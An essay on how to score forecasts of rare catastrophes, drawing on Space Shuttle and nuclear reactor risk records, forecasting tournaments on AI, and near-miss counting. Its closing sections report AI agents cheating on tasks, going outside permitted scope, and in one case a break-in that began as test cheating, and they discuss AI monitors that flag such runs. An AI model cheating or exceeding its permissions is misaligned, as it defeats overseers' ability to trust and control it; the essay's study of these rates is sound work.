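Forecasts of common events are easy to check, but it can take centuries to tell a good forecast of a rare catastrophe from a bad one. The best historical tests come from the Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors. NASA's managers put the risk of losing a Shuttle about a thousand times too low, and reactors have probably had more accidents than their designers calculated, though analysts dispute the count. Forecasters have so far underestimated AI progress, and their accuracy on short-term questions is little guide to whose estimates of catastrophe are better. Minor incidents supply far more data, but using it requires knowing how often a minor incident turns into a major one.

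### Scoring intervals and probabilities

The simplest check on a set of intervals is coverage, the share that contain the outcome. Coverage alone is easy to manipulate, because a forecaster can reach 90% with uninformative intervals by making nine infinitely wide and the tenth so narrow that it almost certainly misses.

An interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For an interval from l to u that should miss a share α of outcomes, the score is

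(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval, or 0 if the outcome is inside)

Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval α is 0.1, so a unit of distance outside the interval adds 20 times as much to the score as a unit of width. Two of the aluminium models gave 90% ranges of 14,000 to 770,000 cycles and 33,000 to 220,000 cycles, with widths of 1.74 and 0.82 in base-10 logarithms. If a specimen breaks at 100,000 cycles, those widths are the scores, and the narrower range scores better. If it breaks at 20,000, the wide range still scores 1.74, but the narrow one scores 5.2.

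Forecasters mostly use two other scores for events that either happen or don't. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are again better, and forecasters do best on average under both by stating the probability they really believe.

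The Brier score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. Suppose a disaster happens after one person put its chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 1.00, while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 11.5, with higher scores being worse on both. The logarithmic score is therefore better for scoring forecasts of catastrophes, although a forecaster who put the chance at zero gets an infinite penalty if the event occurs.

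### When nothing happens

In most years there is no catastrophe, and whoever gave the lowest probability does best on both scores. If the true risk is 1% a year, someone who always says 0% will beat someone who always says 1% in 99 years out of 100. Even over the very long run, their average Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.0100 for the forecaster who says 0% and 0.0099 for the one who says 1%.

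Comparing two forecasts directly shows how long the wait can be. Suppose one forecaster says that a kind of AI system causes a catastrophe at a rate of 0.1% a year, and another says 1%. After T system-years without a catastrophe, the evidence favours the lower rate by a ratio of

e^(−0.001T) / e^(−0.01T) = e^(0.009T)

For the ratio to reach 20 to 1, 0.009T must equal ln 20, or about 3, so T is about 333 system-years. A single catastrophe in that time would cut the ratio to 2 to 1, and there is a 28% chance of at least one even if the lower rate is correct. It would take about 250 years to distinguish between the experts' two figures for a deadly epidemic, 0.3% and 1.5% a year, in the same way.

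Watching many systems at once shortens the wait only if they fail independently. Thirty-three AI models could accumulate 333 system-years in about a decade, but competing models are trained in similar ways and face many of the same attackers. If nobody found a dangerous new technique during that decade, the 33 models' records would be closer to one successful trial than to 33 independent ones.

### The Space Shuttle

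The Shuttle is a rare case in which people wrote down very different probabilities of disaster and the vehicle then flew often enough to test them. Challenger broke up in January 1986, on the 25th Shuttle flight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report of the presidential commission chaired by William Rogers, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

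The estimates for the main engines alone varied as much. The manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300 and an outside consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000.

NASA had data that should have ruled out its managers' figure. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used to launch the Shuttle. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets and 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

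The Shuttle flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011, and two of those flights ended in the loss of the orbiter, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. That is a loss rate of 1.5% per flight, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 5%. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 is inside the interval, while the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 is far below it. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

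The result was this clear only because the managers were so badly wrong. The same record can't distinguish a loss rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 50, because the probability of exactly two losses in 135 flights is about 24% at the first rate and 25% at the second.

### NASA's second look at the early flights

The interval of 0.2% to 5% is based on the assumption that every flight was equally risky. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) drops that assumption and uses NASA's latest risk model, with 30 years of flight experience, to estimate the risk at earlier dates. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) gives the results, as reported by the newspaper Florida Today. The risk was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 on the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011. A later NASA paper gives 1 in 12 for the first flight, which is also near one in ten. The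 engineers whose estimate passed the test above were therefore about ten times too optimistic about the flights they were working on.

On these figures, the chance that all 24 flights before Challenger would succeed was only about 7%. NASA's officials treated those successes as evidence of safety, but by the rule of three, 24 successes exclude only failure risks above about 12% per flight.

Hamlin also found that the risk fell in steps, after accidents, and hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. The risk also sometimes rose. When NASA later stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's external fuel tank, more debris hit the vehicle, which raised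 the risk by about 80%, an increase that a reliability growth model would have missed.

Managers' optimism explains only part of the error. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before Challenger, the true risk was about five times what a detailed risk analysis would have found without the knowledge that came from the two accidents. They estimate that the ratio was still about three before the 87th flight.

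Benjamin and colleagues made similar comparisons for uncrewed rockets. The Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers built in a great hurry, began with a total risk about ten times the risk from known causes. The ratio was about three for the American Atlas. It was about one for Delta, because its designers started with Thor, an older rocket that had failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the unreliable parts. Benjamin and colleagues propose using such ratios to add a margin to a calculated risk. This is sensible for a new rocket, but there is no record of disasters from earlier AI models from which to take the ratio for a new one.

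Risk estimates made in hindsight are also hard to check, because nobody can rerun the early flights. The figures in Florida Today imply an average of 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, and there was one. If those figures were right, the chance of one loss or none was about 25%, so the record doesn't contradict them, but it fits a lower risk better.

NASA also produced a proper failure statement for the Shuttle. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, puts the risk of losing crew and vehicle at 1 in 85 per mission, with a 90% range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. The statement includes the failure, the exposure and many conditions, such as a mission length of 11.4 days. Hamlin and colleagues write that the estimate agrees well with the Shuttle's record, which at the time was two losses in 129 flights, or about 1 in 65.

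This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analysts knew about both accidents when they built the model and the historical average includes flights from before NASA made the vehicle much safer. Only flights after the forecast could test it. Six more followed the 129th, all without a loss. The chance of that was 93% if the risk per flight was 1 in 85, 90% if it was 1 in 59, and 95% if it was 1 in 123.

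### Core damage in nuclear reactors

Nuclear reactors have more operating experience than the Shuttle, and what that experience shows has been debated for longer. The usual measure is core damage frequency, the yearly rate per reactor of accidents that damage the fuel badly enough to endanger the public if its radioactivity escapes. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated this rate at 1 in 20,000 for American reactors.

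Calculated rates for newer designs are much lower. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives about 1 in 1.4 million for a French design, 1 in 2 million for an American one and 1 in 10 million for a Russian one. These rates are so low because several safety systems have to fail together, and if they fail independently, the chance of that is the product of their failure rates. But in 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at Japan's Fukushima plant at once. If each generator had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a year, independently of the rest, the chance of exactly 12 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion.

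By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. Published counts of the accidents in that time differ. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, compares several of them, including one by the analyst Cochran.

| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
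|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Raju, Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Raju, Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Cochran, 2011 | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |

The shortest list has Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Raju adds smaller meltdowns, such as one in 1969 that melted 50 kg of fuel at Saint-Laurent in France, and Cochran adds experimental reactors. Analysts also disagree about whether to count Fukushima once or three times, because three of its reactors melted down. Raju argues for three, since each reactor contributes its own years to the denominator. Counting three is right for an average rate, but one wave hit all three reactors, so they are a single piece of evidence when judging how surprising the record is.

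With Fukushima counted as one accident, the short list has three accidents and the long list has six. If the true rate were one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, as the Reactor Safety Study calculated, the chance of three or more in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 4%, and the chance of six or more would be about 1 in 7,000. The calculated rate therefore looks doubtful if the short list is right and very implausible if the long one is.

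Siu and colleagues object that all these comparisons treat reactors as interchangeable. Chernobyl was very different from an American reactor, and operators everywhere have changed their plants since Three Mile Island. Recent calculations for 61 American reactors put the average chance of an accident at about 1 in 20,000 a year, but individual plants range from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000. American reactors have had one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, and that record alone gives a 90% interval of about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 a year, which includes the calculated average.

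The dispute is therefore largely about whether foreign accidents are evidence about American plants. Siu and colleagues say that the designs differ, but they also acknowledge that the uncertainty ranges on calculated rates usually don't account for errors in the model or scenarios it omits. Those errors are the most likely to be shared between countries, because engineers everywhere use similar methods. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all statistical studies have found that the industry's method underestimates the risk.

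Waiting for more American data does little to show which rate is right. About 100 reactors have a 95% chance of getting through ten years without core damage at the calculated rate, and about a 77% chance at the observed American rate of about 1 in 3,800. The absence of core damage from 2015 to 2024 therefore favours the calculated rate by only 1.2 to 1.

The makers' figures for new designs are even harder to test, because none of the accidents happened in those designs. Showing directly that one of them meets a rate of 1 in 2 million would take about 6 million reactor-years without an accident. Raju finds, however, that a worldwide rate of 1 in 10 million is incompatible with the record, even allowing for steady improvements in safety.

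### How forecasters of AI have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which they forecast AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change and tried to change each other's minds. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The institute went through them in 2025, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

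Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each had assigned to the results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
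| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts in the institute's epidemic study also underestimated AI's progress in virology. But the tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

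Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur. A rule that always predicts "no change" does well on such questions but would miss every catastrophe.

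### Short-term accuracy and long-term risk

In the tournament, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki. The organisers had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of any of the long-term risks.

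That finding is limited because there were only 38 questions and the four AI results are close to a single data point. Someone who failed to predict the progress in mathematics probably failed to predict it in reading too. A real but modest link between accuracy and views on risk could easily have gone undetected.

Near-term results can still correct part of an argument. If a forecaster's 0.38% depended on AI advancing slowly, having underestimated benchmark progress is a reason to raise it. How much to raise it is unclear, since the forecaster may also have believed that capable AI would be easy to control, which benchmarks don't test. Similarly, someone who foresaw the Olympiad result has shown a good understanding of how fast AI improves, but not of whether an AI that can win a gold medal would try to seize power or be able to.

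The outcome won't settle the matter either. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the 0.38% forecast over the 3% forecast by only about 1.03 to 1 (0.9962 to 0.97). Nobody could score the forecasts after an extinction. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and those about technology and milder disasters will be more informative than those about extinction.

### Counting near misses

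When waiting for disasters isn't an option, engineers study precursors, the smaller failures that might have led to one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this systematically since 1979. According to its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, operators must report certain events, and NRC staff use a computer model of the plant to calculate the probability of core damage, given what had already gone wrong. An event counts as a precursor if that probability was at least about 1 in a million, and as an important precursor if it was at least 1 in 10,000.

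In July 2024, for example, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost its outside power supply and shut down automatically. Its emergency generators started as they should. The staff calculated that such an event has a 4 in a million chance of leading to core damage. They reviewed 165 reports that year and found nine precursors, and an inspection identified a tenth (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

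The programme found 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, a period with no core damage, so it has far more data than core damage events alone would provide. But the number of precursors is a poor measure of danger, because two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. Hunter found no overall trend in either the number of precursors or their combined risk.

The programme is also limited because its conditional probabilities come from the same kind of model that analysts use to calculate core damage frequency. If the model leaves out a route to disaster, an event that takes the plant halfway along it will look harmless.

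AI has no equivalent of this programme. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public collection, depends mainly on press reports, so a rise in its numbers could reflect more harm, more AI use or more press interest. The incident reports due under California's SB 53 should be better data, but they will not include the total amount of AI use, which is needed to calculate an incident rate. The nuclear regulator can calculate a rate because it knows how many reactors are running. More importantly, it has a model of each plant that it uses to estimate the probability that an event would lead to a severe accident, and nobody has such a model for an AI agent with internet access.

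### Rates of misbehaviour

In tests of AI agents, at least the number of runs is known. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These differences are large enough to help someone choose an agent for routine work.

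Each such rate depends on how violations are defined and detected. The UK AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating when it goes outside a task's permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The institute has another AI read each run and flag violations, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), the institute gave five leading models 475 runs each on hacking tasks, and all five tried to cheat. The institute's rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks and rules differ.

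Using such a rate to forecast a catastrophe requires two more numbers. If m is the yearly number of minor failures, q is the chance that one of them grows into a catastrophe, and s is the yearly rate of catastrophes that start in some other way, the total rate is

m × q + s

In an invented example, a system has 100 minor failures a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of escalating to severe harm, and other causes add a risk of 0.2% a year. The total risk is 0.3% a year. Cutting minor failures by 90% lowers it only to 0.21%. A developer who reported the 90% cut without knowing the chance of escalation or the risk from other causes would give a misleading impression.

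The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began as an attempt to cheat on a test, which is some evidence that q isn't negligible for cheating. A developer who sees a high cheating rate therefore has good reason to investigate further. But q also depends on what the agent can do and what it can reach. A weak model that cheats in 60% of runs may be unable to break into anything, while a strong one that cheats in 1% may succeed on its first attempt. For the same reason, figures of 4.1% and 0.8% don't mean that one model is five times as likely as another to cause a disaster.

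The largest disasters may also differ in kind from small ones, as a tsunami that floods a whole plant differs from a faulty generator. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* takes its title from "dragon kings", a term for extreme events that don't fit the pattern of lesser ones. For AI, an attack using stolen model weights might not show up in any count of cheating, so this risk would belong in s.

Small failures did give warning of the Challenger disaster. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and a seal of this kind failed in January 1986. Officials had noted that the erosion reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. Nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight,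 so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one. In the formula's terms, NASA had a count of minor failures and had guessed q from the fact that none had yet become a major one.

He found something similar in the main engines, whose turbine blades kept cracking. The FAA treats a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a complete break, and by that definition no engine had failed. A developer under pressure to release a model could likewise narrow its definition of cheating, which would lower its published rate without changing the model's behavior.
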